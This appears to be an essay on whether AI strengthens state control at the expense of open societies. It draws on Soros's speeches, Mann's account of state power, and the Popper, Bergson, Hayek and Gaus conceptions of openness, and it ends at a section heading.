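# Does AI-driven concentration of state power threaten open societies?

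## The argument and its origins

The philosopher Karl Popper popularised the distinction between open and closed societies in the 1940s. Members of an open society may criticise its rules and rulers and change them peacefully, while a closed society puts one or both beyond challenge. George Soros, a hedge-fund manager influenced by Popper at the London School of Economics, later spent much of his fortune promoting open societies through his Open Society Foundations.

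Since the late 2010s, George Soros and several other writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) favours closed societies over open ones. They worry that software able to watch, sort and predict the behaviour of millions of people will shift decisions and the means of coercion away from citizens, courts, legislatures and local bodies. These powers would move towards a central authority, meaning whoever has final control of a state's police, army and administration. Soros made the argument in a speech in January 2019, nearly four years before the release of ChatGPT.

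### Soros's speeches, 2019 to 2023

In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, Soros (2019) said that AI was giving repressive regimes "instruments of control", and that these gave authoritarian regimes an "inherent advantage" over open societies. His example was China, where he expected the government to gather the growing information about each person into a central database, use algorithms to judge whether that person threatened the one-party state, and treat the person accordingly. He called this the social credit system and acknowledged that it was not yet fully operational. The system China actually built is looser than the one he described.

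Any government can buy the same software, but Soros gave two reasons why the advantage would go to authoritarian ones. Instruments of control are useful to a ruler who wants to control people, but in an open society they endanger the freedom that the state is there to protect. He also thought that open societies must regulate the companies that make such tools, while an authoritarian government can declare them national champions and back them.

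Three years later, in *George Soros on China*, Soros (2022) put the claim more carefully. He granted that AI is neutral in theory but maintained that its effect in practice is "asymmetric". He thought Covid-19 had made matters worse by making the use of personal data for public control look legitimate. He also argued, in a passage that people who quote the speech tend to leave out, that Xi Jinping was unlikely to succeed, even though Xi collects more data on his citizens than any ruler in history. Soros reasoned that because Xi rules by intimidation, nobody dares to tell him what he does not want to hear, and the gap between his beliefs and reality widens.

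In *Remarks Delivered at the 2022 World Economic Forum in Davos*, Soros (2022) repeated both halves of the argument that May and added two forecasts. He said that Xi might well not get a third term, and that Xi would never give up his Zero Covid policy because he could not admit a mistake. Xi got the term in October and dropped the policy in December. The following February, in *Remarks Delivered at the 2023 Munich Security Conference*, Soros (2023) attributed the reversal to popular pressure and conceded that Xi would probably keep power in the short term because he controlled the instruments of repression. He was still convinced that Xi would not hold office for life. The episode complicates both sides of the debate, because a heavily surveilled population forced a change of policy but did not remove the ruler.

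After the release of ChatGPT, Soros (2023) put the argument most bluntly, writing in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* that AI "helps closed societies and poses a mortal threat to open societies". He now doubted that regulation could help, because rules would have to bind every country, and open and closed societies disagree about what to regulate and why. He also raised the prospect of AI-made disinformation in the 2024 American election, a danger that does not require an authoritarian government.

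### Four premises

Soros never laid the argument out in steps, and the speeches leave gaps. To reach its full conclusion it needs four premises:

1. AI makes control cheaper, or makes central decisions better.
2. States are well placed to capture that gain.
3. The gain weakens what keeps a society open.
4. The change is hard to reverse.

Premise 1 joins two claims with "or", and either could be true without the other. Soros relies on the claim that AI reduces the resources needed for control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari relies on the claim that AI improves central decisions, arguing that it could let a central authority process information that dispersed systems used to handle better.

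The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 can be tested by comparing the cost of monitoring a person or running an office with and without AI, or by checking whether central decisions have become more accurate. Premise 2 depends on whether ministries, companies, or citizens and their lawyers adopt AI fastest and benefit most from it. Evidence for premise 3 would be a decline in criticism, judicial independence or electoral competition where governments adopt these tools, after allowing for other causes. Administrative gains, such as faster tax processing, are not evidence of such a decline. Testing premise 4 requires comparing whether regimes with these tools outlast similar regimes without them, through leadership successions, economic slumps and lost wars. The tools are too new for anyone to have tested this over a generation.

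One can consistently accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4. Suppose a government uses AI to find and jail opposition organisers for fifteen years. The ruler then dies, the leadership splits over the succession, and the winning faction calls free elections. In this case, AI made control easier, the state captured the benefit and openness suffered badly, but the change was reversible. Soros's position is close to this. In the 2019 speech, he spoke of the "mortal threat" but also said that the desire for freedom cannot be repressed forever. By 2022 he was arguing that rule by fear leads to the mistakes that bring rulers down.

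Still, a ruler can fall without the society reopening. Soros hoped in 2022 for a less repressive successor to Xi, but such a successor could leave one-party rule intact. "Hard to reverse" may therefore describe a ruler's tenure, a regime, or the closed society itself, and the period may be ten years or two hundred. The most extreme version is lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to persist over a stated period.

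### What AI does for a government in late 2026

Premise 1 depends mainly on two kinds of system. One is the predictive system, which learns from past records which features went with some outcome, then scores new cases by their resemblance to the old ones. Brazil's Alice, for example, scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion, and it helped to cut the time taken to process an audit from 400 days to 8, according to the OECD survey *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Because Alice is used to scrutinise officials and contractors, the faster control supports accountability in this case.

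The same technique can be applied to citizens. In early 2024, Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet filter, was working on profiles of people drawn from telecommunications, social media and location data, according to leaked documents described in Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*. AI models were meant to identify people who might become dissidents. The work appeared to be at the research stage, and American export controls on advanced chips seem to have slowed it. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build, but they do not establish that anyone can predict dissent. They also suggest that a state's favour is not enough to turn a firm into a leading company if it lacks chips.

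Both systems depend on data, which is why data keep coming up in arguments about AI and power. A system needs records of many past cases to learn a pattern, and linked records about a person to score them. A phone's location on one evening reveals little by itself, but combined with contacts, posts and the locations of other phones, it can reveal a meeting and who attended. States already hold tax, court and identity records, and they can compel companies to hand over more. But governments may struggle to use the records they hold. The OECD lists old computer systems and difficulty sharing good data among the obstacles they face.

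The other kind of system is the AI agent, which makes decisions and pursues a set goal with limited supervision (The National, *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates launched four in May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and aims to move half of government services to such systems within two years. In Ajman, one of the emirates, an assistant can now renew a trade licence from start to finish, first arranging the renewal of the tenancy contract with the municipality if that has lapsed. Abu Dhabi's service platform has 3.8 million users and processes 95% of requests with AI. These details come from *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) by WAM, the state news agency, so the figures are the government's own.

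American agencies are starting similar work. Google's new government platform has been in preview since October, and its early users include the federal health department and the state of Missouri. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reported that the platform can compare bids with procurement rules, analyse regulations and check citizens' pay stubs and leases. It can also handle redactions in records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of this is paperwork, but redaction also determines what citizens get to learn about their government.

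The difference that matters for Soros's argument is roughly that prediction lets a few officials decide where to look, while agents reduce the number of officials needed to act on the findings.

The OECD found that 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government, with 31 using it for internal processes and only 13 for policymaking. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, before agents like the Emirati ones, and omits the United States and Germany. Only 10 of the 36 countries measured the effects of their AI systems in any way. As a general claim about government, then, premise 1 rests on some impressive cases and on estimates. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites one such estimate, from the Alan Turing Institute, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in Britain.

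Premise 2 is less certain. The same OECD study found that governments trail the private sector in using AI, and many rent commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. However, the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examined a non-representative sample of 200 government uses and found few that opened opportunities to citizens, civil society groups or businesses.

AI can also help citizens challenge the state. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, a columnist described asking a personal AI agent whether the council tax band on a house was fair. The agent replied that the band was higher than all the neighbours' and proposed next steps. The columnist estimated that it could have researched, written and filed an appeal for about 12p. British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared in 2022. AI may have contributed,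 but appeals can rise for many reasons. Even a well-drafted appeal is of little use in a country where no independent body will hear it.

### Power through society and power over it

Even if states do capture much of the gain, it does not follow that their societies will close. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two senses in which a state can be strong. Infrastructural power is the capacity to carry out decisions throughout society, whoever makes them. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. A Roman emperor could have a man killed on a whim, but only if the man was within reach. A modern democracy can tax almost every wage at source, but its prime minister cannot seize a rival's house. Mann sorted states into four types according to whether each kind of power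 was high or low.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Licence renewals in Ajman and faster audits in Brazil are gains in infrastructural power. Premise 3 also requires that such gains turn into despotic power or remove the limits on it. Mann's history doesn't support this as a general claim. He argued that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. But he allowed that as a state's reach grows, despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, becomes more likely, even in democracies where dominant groups keep the state in check. On that view, a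 society could stay open for most of its members while closing for a minority.

Mann's essay also bears on premise 2. He argued that no technique of power inherently belongs to the state, and that techniques spread. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of temple storehouses and then helped hold the first empires together. Once scripts became simpler, traders, village priests and small city-states took them up, and literacy began to undermine the despotism it had supported. This process took well over a thousand years, which makes the precedent less encouraging. Techniques have also spread to the state, as when the Soviet state used methods of surveillance and accounting like those that capitalist firms had pioneered.

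Mann's label "authoritarian" covers Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which most political scientists class as totalitarian. In the more usual sense, an authoritarian regime bars real competition for power, and a totalitarian one also seeks to control private life and belief. Linz and Stepan's *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes* distinguishes the two on four dimensions. Authoritarian rule allows some pluralism, has no elaborate ideology, seldom mobilises the population, and stays within limits that are ill-defined but fairly predictable. Totalitarian rule eliminates nearly all independent groups, promotes a utopian ideology, mobilises people through obligatory organisations, and has leaders whose power has no defined limits. It is also rare. Of 125 countries that were not stable democracies between 1978 and 1987, Linz and Stepan counted nine that had the lowest score on a standard scale of rights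 in every year.

Soros predicted in 2019 that authoritarian regimes, if they succeeded, would become totalitarian, and Roger Berkowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) discusses his later remarks alongside Hannah Arendt's work. The prediction has some logic, since policing private life takes an enormous amount of labour, which AI could supply. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) make this case about a Chinese law, in force since the summer, that forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. They argue that only AI could provide the labour to enforce such a broad law. They infer this from the law's scope, which doesn't show how much enforcement will take place. AI monitoring would also supply only part of what Linz and Stepan describe as totalitarianism, because a regime would still have to want a utopia and mobilise people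 towards it.

### Three different dangers

Soros's phrase "a mortal threat to open societies" covers at least three situations, and evidence about one of them often does duty for another.

An existing autocracy may use AI to strengthen its control. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) describes a Communist Party that increasingly relies on "intelligentization", the integration of AI into internal security work, and warns that trying to remove old vulnerabilities this way might create new ones. Tighter control in China would not end an existing open society, but people there could lose the prospect of one, so the dispute is mostly about premise 4.

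A democracy may close from within, as elected leaders escape the courts, legislatures and elections that constrain them, and Soros fears this too. In his Munich speech he discussed Narendra Modi, Recep Tayyip Erdogan and Donald Trump at length but never mentioned AI, and his warnings about AI were mainly about China. In this case the argument depends mainly on premise 3. Evidence from Chinese policing is of little help in judging that premise, because China has no independent courts or competitive elections for AI to weaken.

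AI may also help one state dominate others. In 2019 Soros urged the United States to crack down on the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE before they could dominate 5G mobile networks. In Munich he spoke of open and closed societies fighting for "global domination". This threat depends on which state gains power from AI and how far it gets ahead of its rivals. The dominant state might even be an open society at home. Exports of surveillance software can be mistaken for this kind of domination. The Chinese company Geedge has sold its network tools to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan, which helps those governments watch their own people, but the sales lead to Chinese domination only if Beijing gains a hold over the buyers.

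## What makes a society open

Whether any of these dangers would close a society depends on what "open" means, and the writers who gave the word its political sense disagreed about it. Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who coined the term "open society", meant something rather different from Popper, who tied it to criticism and peaceful change. Even those who share Popper's view disagree over which institutions or habits of mind openness requires.

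### Loyalty to a group and love of humanity

In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), Bergson described a closed society as one whose members hold together, care nothing for the rest of humanity and stay ready for attack or defence. A nation of fifty million is as closed as a village if its members' sense of duty stops at the border.

Bergson's evidence came from war. In peacetime, people say they owe respect for life and property to every human being. When war breaks out, killing, pillaging and deceiving the enemy become praiseworthy almost at once. Bergson thought such a quick and general change would be impossible if people had really learned duties to humanity. He concluded that they had learned duties to members of their own society, which were described as duties to everyone.

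Bergson held that love of humanity differs in kind from love of family or country, and that people don't reach it by gradually widening their affection. Loving a family or a country means preferring some people to others, and it can go together with hatred, whereas love of humanity excludes no one. Closed morality works through social pressure, while open morality spreads by example, when people want to resemble a prophet or a saint. An open society would in principle include everyone. Bergson thought that societies had only ever opened momentarily, and that each opening left something behind in laws and customs before the society closed again.

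Institutions play a small part in this. Bergson called democracy the political system furthest from nature, and the only one that tries to go beyond the closed society, because it gives people inviolable rights. But Lefebvre (2016), in *Bergson et les droits de l'homme*, argues that Bergson valued even human rights mainly as a way of transforming the person, and less as a protection against abuse. The open society then depends on exceptional people. Jean-Louis Fabiani objects, in a chapter of *Open Society Unresolved* (Royer and Matei, 2023), that great mystics are always in short supply.

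A defender can answer that openness already exists inside closed societies and that people can reach it through mystical experience, so it is not a distant utopia. Lovasz (2023) reads Bergson this way in *Henri Bergson's Open Society*. But openness in this sense is useless for judging governments, because no observer could tell from a state's laws or conduct whether its citizens had had the experience. For political purposes, the idea leaves a narrower, practical test of whether a society extends to outsiders the protections it gives its own members.

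### Criticising rules and removing rulers

Popper knew Bergson's distinction but set it aside as religious. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he distinguished societies by how people regard the rules they live under. His definition, quoted by Neil McInnes in The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement*, contrasts a "magical or tribal or collectivist society" with one in which "individuals are confronted with personal decisions". By "magical" Popper meant that members do not separate custom from nature. To them, a rule about who may marry whom is as fixed as the sunrise, and nobody is responsible for it. Once people see that human beings made the rule, they can ask whether it is a good one, and they are responsible if they keep it.

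Popper first developed this position in the philosophy of science. No number of observations can prove a theory, but a single failed prediction can show that something in it is wrong. Knowledge therefore grows when people look for errors. A policy is also a kind of prediction, since a minister who cuts a benefit expects certain results. If the policy fails and the people who see the results are afraid to report them, the mistake goes uncorrected.

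This is why Popper favoured what he called piecemeal engineering, the reform of one institution at a time, over attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. His examples included unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and budgets to counter depressions. A government that gets one of these wrong does limited damage and can adjust, but one that changes everything at once can hardly tell which change did the harm.

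The same fear of uncorrected mistakes shaped Popper's view of democracy. Political philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, and had answered the wise, the workers or the people. Popper thought this was the wrong question, because any answer invites people to trust the chosen ruler too much. He asked instead how to limit bad rulers and remove them without bloodshed. Writing in Der Spiegel (1987), he said that there are only two forms of state, those where people can remove a government without bloodshed and those where they cannot. Britain and Denmark belonged to the first group although they are monarchies, and the German Democratic Republic belonged to the second despite its name. A year later, in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) still doubted that readers had understood his theory, which he did not see as one of "the rule of the people".

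In an aside in the *Spiegel* article, Popper complained that officials also rule, that voters can hold them to account only with difficulty, and that Sweden's tax bureaucracy exercised dictatorial powers. Whether or not he was right about Sweden, he had seen a gap in his own criterion, since voters may replace the cabinet while the bureaucracy carries on as before.

Popper's criterion, that voters can remove a government without bloodshed, has a second gap. It avoids disputes about whether "the people" can ever rule, but, as Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* points out, it doesn't help when voters remove the politicians who believe in democracy. An election can meet the criterion and still be the last one that does, so the criterion has to cover more than one change of government.

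### General rules among strangers

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, usually wrote of the "Great Society", a phrase of Adam Smith's, and treated it as another name for Popper's open society. He thought millions of strangers with different aims can live together by following abstract rules that serve no particular purpose. A law against theft, for example, leaves people free to pursue their own aims, whereas an order to grow wheat makes them serve somebody else's plan. Hayek wanted law to consist of rules like the one against theft, binding the powerful and the poor alike. He did not want judges to bend them for sympathetic cases, because he thought a law that depends on who is being judged becomes arbitrary.

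Democracies should therefore not attempt too much. Cato Unbound's *Living Better Together* (2011) explains Hayek's view that citizens of a democracy can agree on general rules but not on specific values, and that pressing for agreement on values breeds conflict. Liberalism is a doctrine about what the law should be, while democracy is a way of deciding what it is, so a majority can adopt illiberal laws. Hayek also doubted that a central body could use knowledge scattered among millions of people, but his case for general rules does not depend only on that doubt, because even a perfectly informed planner would have to choose between different people's ends.

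Hayek was not confident that such a society could last. In *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), the philosopher Gerald Gaus drew three worries from Hayek's work. In the passage that Cafe Hayek (2022) reproduces, the worries are roughly that the open society conflicts with our deepest moral intuitions, that we cannot fully understand what its rules are for, and that it has grown beyond our ability to govern it.

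Gaus was more hopeful about human nature than Hayek. Hayek feared that instincts formed in small bands, above all the instinct to share equally, would turn people against a market society. Gaus found in the anthropology that hunter-gatherers also resisted bullies and would-be chiefs. According to the Niskanen Center's *Can Open Societies Survive*, he concluded that people mind being bossed about more than they mind others having more. Some of these inherited instincts therefore favour an open society. Nick Cowen, who reviewed Gaus's book, cautions that this kind of argument is fragile, because a new fossil or a different reading of an old site could change the conclusion.

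Gaus's most original answer addresses how people who disagree about morality, and even about what makes anything moral, could accept the same rules. He pointed out that they care both about which rule is best and about whether other people follow it, but they weigh the two differently. Some hold out for the rule they prefer, while others will follow a rule they like less if enough people do.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why those differences help. Suppose sixty people in a group of a hundred follow rule A and forty follow rule B. The sixty will never switch, but each of the forty would if enough people followed A. If all forty need to see 65 followers, nobody switches. Now suppose ten would switch at 60 followers, ten at 70, ten at 80 and ten at 90. The first ten switch immediately, which brings the total to 70 and leads the next ten to switch, and so on until all hundred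 follow A. The forty now have a higher average threshold, 75 rather than 65, but the group reaches agreement because their thresholds vary.

The Niskanen Center describes Gaus's computer model as a proof of concept, not a description of any real society. The model supports the claim that diversity need not prevent agreement and sometimes promotes it, but it does not show whether the agreement is fair. In the example, the last ten people give in because ninety others have, and a cruel rule could spread the same way. Gaus's reply was that people must have good reasons of their own to accept a rule, and that a workable set of rules includes tolerance, which means not blaming others for breaking rules that only make sense within a morality they do not share. A Catholic, for example, does no wrong by not going to Mecca. Cowen is persuaded that open societies can stay stable amid deep disagreement,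 but not that Gaus found a compelling justification for them.

Gaus agreed with Hayek that nobody can steer a whole complex society towards a chosen goal. He thought that local groups could still govern themselves, as fishing communities do when they agree on catch limits, and that a state could spread what worked and penalise free riders. He also thought that markets and democracy remained useful at the national level because they pick up local information. This last view is closer to Popper's piecemeal reform than Gaus's criticism of Popper suggests.

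### Soros's shorthand

Soros started from Popper's idea of the open society and later departed from it somewhat. The Open Society Fund, which he set up in 1979, aimed to help open up closed societies, reduce the deficiencies of open ones and promote critical thinking. Forty years later, in the Davos speech on AI, he used "open society" as "shorthand" for a society with the rule of law instead of rule by one individual, where the state's role is to protect human rights and individual freedom. In his personal view, an open society should also pay special attention to people who suffer discrimination or exclusion.

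Soros's shorthand leaves out elections and criticism, though he still seems to have cared about them. In the same speech he recalled that the Chinese reformers he met in the 1980s liked Popper's ideas but kept a respect for hierarchy, whereas he wanted everyone to have a vote. The omission still affects his argument, because if openness consists of individual freedom under law, an instrument of control threatens it directly, even before anyone tampers with an election.

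One remark in Soros's speech is closer to Bergson than to Popper. He said that even governments that want to protect freedom put their own citizens' freedom ahead of freedom as a general principle, and that his foundations therefore look after people whom no government defends.

### Where the accounts conflict

A society's openness can lie in people's attitudes or in their institutions. Hayek, and Soros in 2019, focus mostly on law. Popper wanted both open attitudes and open institutions, because he thought institutions work properly over the long run only with the support of traditions. One of these traditions was an attitude he called reasonableness, a readiness to argue instead of fighting and to learn from the other side.

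Gaus came to think that this asked too much. In a 2017 essay he called Popper's conception "sectarian" because it makes enemies of people who follow traditional rules or doubt the power of reason, and so drives them back to the tribalism it opposes. His main example was the United States Supreme Court of the 1950s and 1960s. He agreed with some of its decisions but argued that it provoked a backlash by extending rights further than the public's shared morality could accommodate.

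Piers Norris Turner defends Popper against Gaus in Royer and Matei's collection, and his account of what Popper believed is much more convincing. Popper said in 1969 that all men are religious, himself included. He respected tradition, and he objected to dogma only when its holders refused to examine it. Turner also finds the example of the Court odd, since much civil rights law appealed to impartial treatment under general rules, which Hayek and Gaus should have welcomed. But Gaus's underlying question, whether free institutions can survive when many citizens never adopt a critical attitude, doesn't depend on his reading of Popper. Turner accepts that evidence could show Popper's answer to be wrong. Gaus (2018) described moral diversity as a "critical resource" for discovering better ways of living. If he is right, a society that admits only self-critical people loses some of what it might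 learn about how to live.

The dispute is also about how far inclusion should yield to criticism, a conflict that no definition of an open society removes. Popper was prepared to exclude some people, though fewer than his critics imply. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant views as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he reserved the right to use force against people who reject argument itself. A law that shields a minority's beliefs from all mockery would be inclusive but would close off criticism, while unlimited freedom to attack the minority would protect criticism but make the society less inclusive.

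A society can also have democracy or liberty without the other. A monarch whom nobody can vote out might still publish general rules, obey them and leave people alone. That country would come close to Hayek's ideal but fail Popper's criterion. An assembly that wins a fair election and closes a minority's schools has the reverse problem. Cowen notes that Gaus had little to say about apparently stable regimes that are not democratic, and wonders whether liberals' commitment to democracy is fundamental or contingent.

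Hong Kong gives some reason to think the link between liberty and the power to remove rulers is more than contingent. In the last decades of British rule it had independent courts and a lively press, though residents could not vote out the governor, whom London appointed. Its civil society is now in retreat under pressure from Beijing, as Kenneth Ka-Lok Chan describes in Royer and Matei. Residents could not remove the people responsible, so their liberties lasted for as long as their rulers were willing to allow them.

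Hayek distrusted deliberate redesign of a society's rules in the service of some common purpose. Popper was readier to legislate, and would have had the state insure the unemployed and counter depressions. Shearmur (2008), in *Popper's Critique of 'Free-Market Ideology'*, finds that Popper's views on the role of government do not always fit easily within classical liberalism. Mark Notturno, whom Royer and Matei cite, overstates the difference when he says that for Popper a society opens when its people recognise that they can change the laws, while for Hayek changing the laws closes it. On Gaus's reading, Hayek's framework of rules evolves constantly.

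Finally, some restrictions don't come from governments. Popper's closed society runs on taboo, which doesn't need police to enforce it, so a village that shuns unbelievers may be closed even if the law lets them think what they like. Gaus worried less about private restrictions, because private property lets groups with different norms follow them on their own premises, which he saw as a condition of tolerance. This works as long as people can go elsewhere, but less well if one firm employs the whole town. The AI argument is about states, so private restrictions matter to it mainly when a government can use them. Soros warned of this in 2018, describing an alliance between authoritarian states and "data rich IT monopolies" that would combine corporate surveillance with the state's own.

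### Objections to the concept

Given these disagreements, a sceptic may doubt that "open society" means anything definite. Royer and Matei concede that its originators left the term underspecified and that many authors use it in a title without discussing it. The political theorist Mark Lilla goes further and calls it an "oxymoron", since every society is closed to somebody. The editors reply that Lilla may be confusing an open society with open borders. That seems right for Popper's version, since a country can control immigration and still let its members criticise and replace the government. The reply is weaker for Bergson's, which includes all of humanity.

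Royer and Matei also suggest that because open societies value criticism, the concept of an open society should itself be open to dispute. That is a fair philosophical point, but it doesn't help someone decide whether Hungary or Singapore is an open society. For that, it is better to split the concept into parts and judge a country on each one separately.

Popper's treatment of Plato has attracted more anger than anything else in the book. According to The Hedgehog Review (2022), it began as a digression in a work about historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people prophesy its course. The digression grew into an argument that Plato was an enemy of open inquiry and a forerunner of totalitarianism. *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies* (Kierstead, 2019) describes the worldwide controversy that followed. The classicist Ronald Levinson replied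 with a book defending Plato.

Popper's case for removable governments and piecemeal reform doesn't depend on what Plato thought, so it would stand even if the critics are right that he misread the *Republic*. But a misreading would weaken his support for a psychological claim, that free societies cause a lasting unease, which he called the "strain of civilization". He used Athens as evidence for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he believed closed societies satisfy a deep need for regularity and a common life, and that this need drove some Athenians to try to return to one. If Plato was not a reactionary, Popper loses his main example, though he also had more recent evidence in Nazism, which ruled Vienna while he wrote in exile.

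McInnes makes the same observation as a complaint, saying that Popper's open society sounds like a "cold, draughty place" to people with older loyalties. This is a reason to expect some citizens to want less openness, and it may partly explain the appeal of strong leaders, but it doesn't show that these citizens would be better off with a government they could not remove.

Soros himself raised a more damaging objection in 2007. He argued that American political operatives such as Karl Rove and Frank Luntz, using techniques from advertising and cognitive science, had exposed a flaw in Popper's view. If skilled campaigners can manipulate what voters believe, free debate need not bring anyone closer to the truth. Soros said free speech, free elections and the separation of powers would not be enough without a public that cares about the truth and punishes politicians it catches lying.

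Popper's view can be partly defended, because voters don't need to understand policy to remove a government. They need only notice that things have gone badly, and people usually know whether their wages arrived or their sons came home. But manipulation can misdirect the blame, and voters who believe that foreigners caused a slump will re-elect the ministers who caused it. Soros's remedy also has a difficulty, since it relies on the public to catch deceptions that, by his own account, the public is bad at detecting. The case for elections survives the objection, but without any assurance that elections will correct mistakes.

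### Four tests

Most of what these writers wanted from an open society fits under four tests.

| Test | A society passes if | Writers who stress it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | its people can replace their rulers peacefully, and will still be able to next time | Popper |
| Criticism | people can find out what a policy does, attack it without penalty and get it changed | Popper, Soros in 1979 |
| Private life | there is a sphere of personal life and association that the state may not enter at will | Hayek, Gaus, Soros in 2019 |
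| Inclusion | minorities and outsiders have protections comparable to those of the majority | Bergson, Soros in 2019 |

Societies pass these tests to different degrees, and can do well on one but badly on another. Hong Kong around 1990 did well on criticism and private life but badly on removal. In practice, passing one test helps a society pass the others, since an opposition that cannot meet in private will struggle to replace those in power. But that is a causal claim that needs evidence, so it should not be part of the definition.

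### A popular government and its cameras

Suppose a country's voters have just re-elected their government by a wide margin. Parliament has followed its normal procedure to pass a law under which cameras identify everyone in every public place, without error. Police may search the records only for purposes listed in the law, and judges review the searches. Most citizens are pleased, because stolen cars and missing children are found within an hour. Is this society still open?

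By the removal test, the society is open. The next election will take place on time, the opposition can campaign against the cameras, and the government will leave if the opposition wins. But passing the test after one year does not prove that the society will pass it after ten. The records show who visited the opposition's offices and which official met which journalist, and an incumbent who misused them would have a large advantage in later elections. A new government would inherit the records, and its ministers may want to keep them.

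The effect on criticism depends on facts that the story leaves out. Newspapers may denounce the cameras, but to criticize them usefully they need to know how many searches the police made and whom they looked for. Ian Hosein examined a similar problem in an article on the travel controls that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Royer and Matei, he thought the lack of public deliberation endangered the open society more than the surveillance measures themselves did. By that standard, a country would still count as open if it debated its cameras, published the figures and reviewed the law every few years.

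Hosein's standard may be too generous. Criticism of a government often begins with an official who tells a reporter something in confidence. If every walk across town leaves a record, the official has to trust that nobody will look. The system's accuracy makes this worse, because the official could more easily deny a meeting if the cameras often got names wrong. Reporters could end up with less and less to publish, even if they remained completely free to publish it. We need evidence to determine how strong this effect is, and whether it occurs at all under honest judges.

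The country looks worst on private life, though the failure is surprisingly hard to prove. The law satisfies Hayek's demand for general rules because it is public, applies to everyone, including the prime minister, and orders nobody to do anything. A defender can add that the state learns nothing secret, since neighbours have always been able to see people in the street. But a neighbour sees one errand and soon forgets it, while the state, which can arrest people, now holds a record of every errand, including visits to a clinic, a mosque or a trade union.

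Whether the country passes therefore depends on what protection means. If it means that officials do not interfere, the country passes as long as they show restraint. If it means that officials lack the power to enter people's private affairs at will, the answer depends on whether the judges and the list of permitted purposes amount to a real barrier. Both limit only searches, and nothing limits the collection of data. A simple majority in parliament could also lengthen the list. The country therefore seems to fail, or at best has a protected sphere that a bad government could quickly abolish.

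The cameras meet the standard of inclusion only in part. They identify everybody correctly, so the familiar complaint that such systems make more errors with some groups does not apply, and everyone is formally treated equally. But being identified harms some people more than others. A civil servant on the way to lunch loses little, while a refugee whose papers have expired, or a gay teenager from a strict family, may lose a great deal. The government's popularity does not protect them, because the majority approves of a measure that mainly harms others, and foreigners cannot vote. Hayek would consider this equal treatment, but Soros's special concern for people who cannot defend themselves would require much more, such as a ban on using the records for deportation.

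The verdicts differ because the tests measure different things. Removal and criticism concern whether the country can correct itself later, while private life and inclusion concern what the state can already do to people, and to which people. In Mann's terms, the cameras greatly increase the state's infrastructural power but leave its despotic power roughly unchanged. Popper's criterion mainly measures despotic power, so anyone who thinks a person can be unfree under a government that is easy to remove will also want a test that measures infrastructural power.

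Changing details of the story confirms this. If the government becomes unpopular, the result for private life stays the same. If the cameras start making mistakes, the main change is in inclusion, or how whichever group they misidentify fares. If the president postpones the election, the society fails on removal even with every camera switched off.

### Which kind of openness AI would threaten

Each version of the AI argument relies on a different test of openness. Soros's claim that AI makes control cheaper is primarily about private life. It bears on whether people can criticise and remove their rulers only if people who know the state is watching stop objecting and organising.

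Harari claims that AI could improve central decisions. If AI helps a ministry regularly forecast better than its critics, officials may come to regard the critics as a waste of time. Even if AI forecasts well, Popper would answer that a better forecaster is still fallible, and Hayek that no forecast can settle which ends people should pursue.

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines could make rulers harder to remove, in a wider sense of removal than Popper's. Voters in a dictatorship cannot dismiss the ruler, but officers may refuse to fire and clerks may stop work. A ruler who no longer needed them would be free of this check, which remains even without elections. Control of information affects criticism directly and removal indirectly, because voters blame the wrong people. When a president uses AI to escape courts and legislatures, the danger is that voters will be unable to remove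 him at the next election or the one after. If one state used AI to dominate others, it would fail on inclusion. Its own citizens might enjoy every freedom while governing foreigners who had no say, which is very nearly Bergson's closed society.

People who define an open society differently can easily argue past each other. A critic of Soros might point out that voters in democracies full of cameras still vote their governments out. That is a good reply to someone who predicts the end of elections, but it doesn't address Soros's 2019 definition, which is about individual freedom under law. Similarly, a count of new surveillance laws in Europe may show that private life is losing protection there, but it cannot show that Europeans are losing the power to replace their rulers.

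Popper and Gaus were both optimistic that an open society, once closed, would not stay closed. Popper held that people who have become aware of individuality and criticism cannot go back to the tribe. Gaus, in a closing passage quoted by the Niskanen Center, wrote that "only great and sustained coercion" can hold back the open society, and that diversity blocked in one place will appear in another. He didn't say how long this would take. His confidence seems to rest partly on such coercion being hard to sustain because it takes so many resources, and Soros claims that AI removes the need for most of them.

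## Whether AI lets the centre use dispersed knowledge

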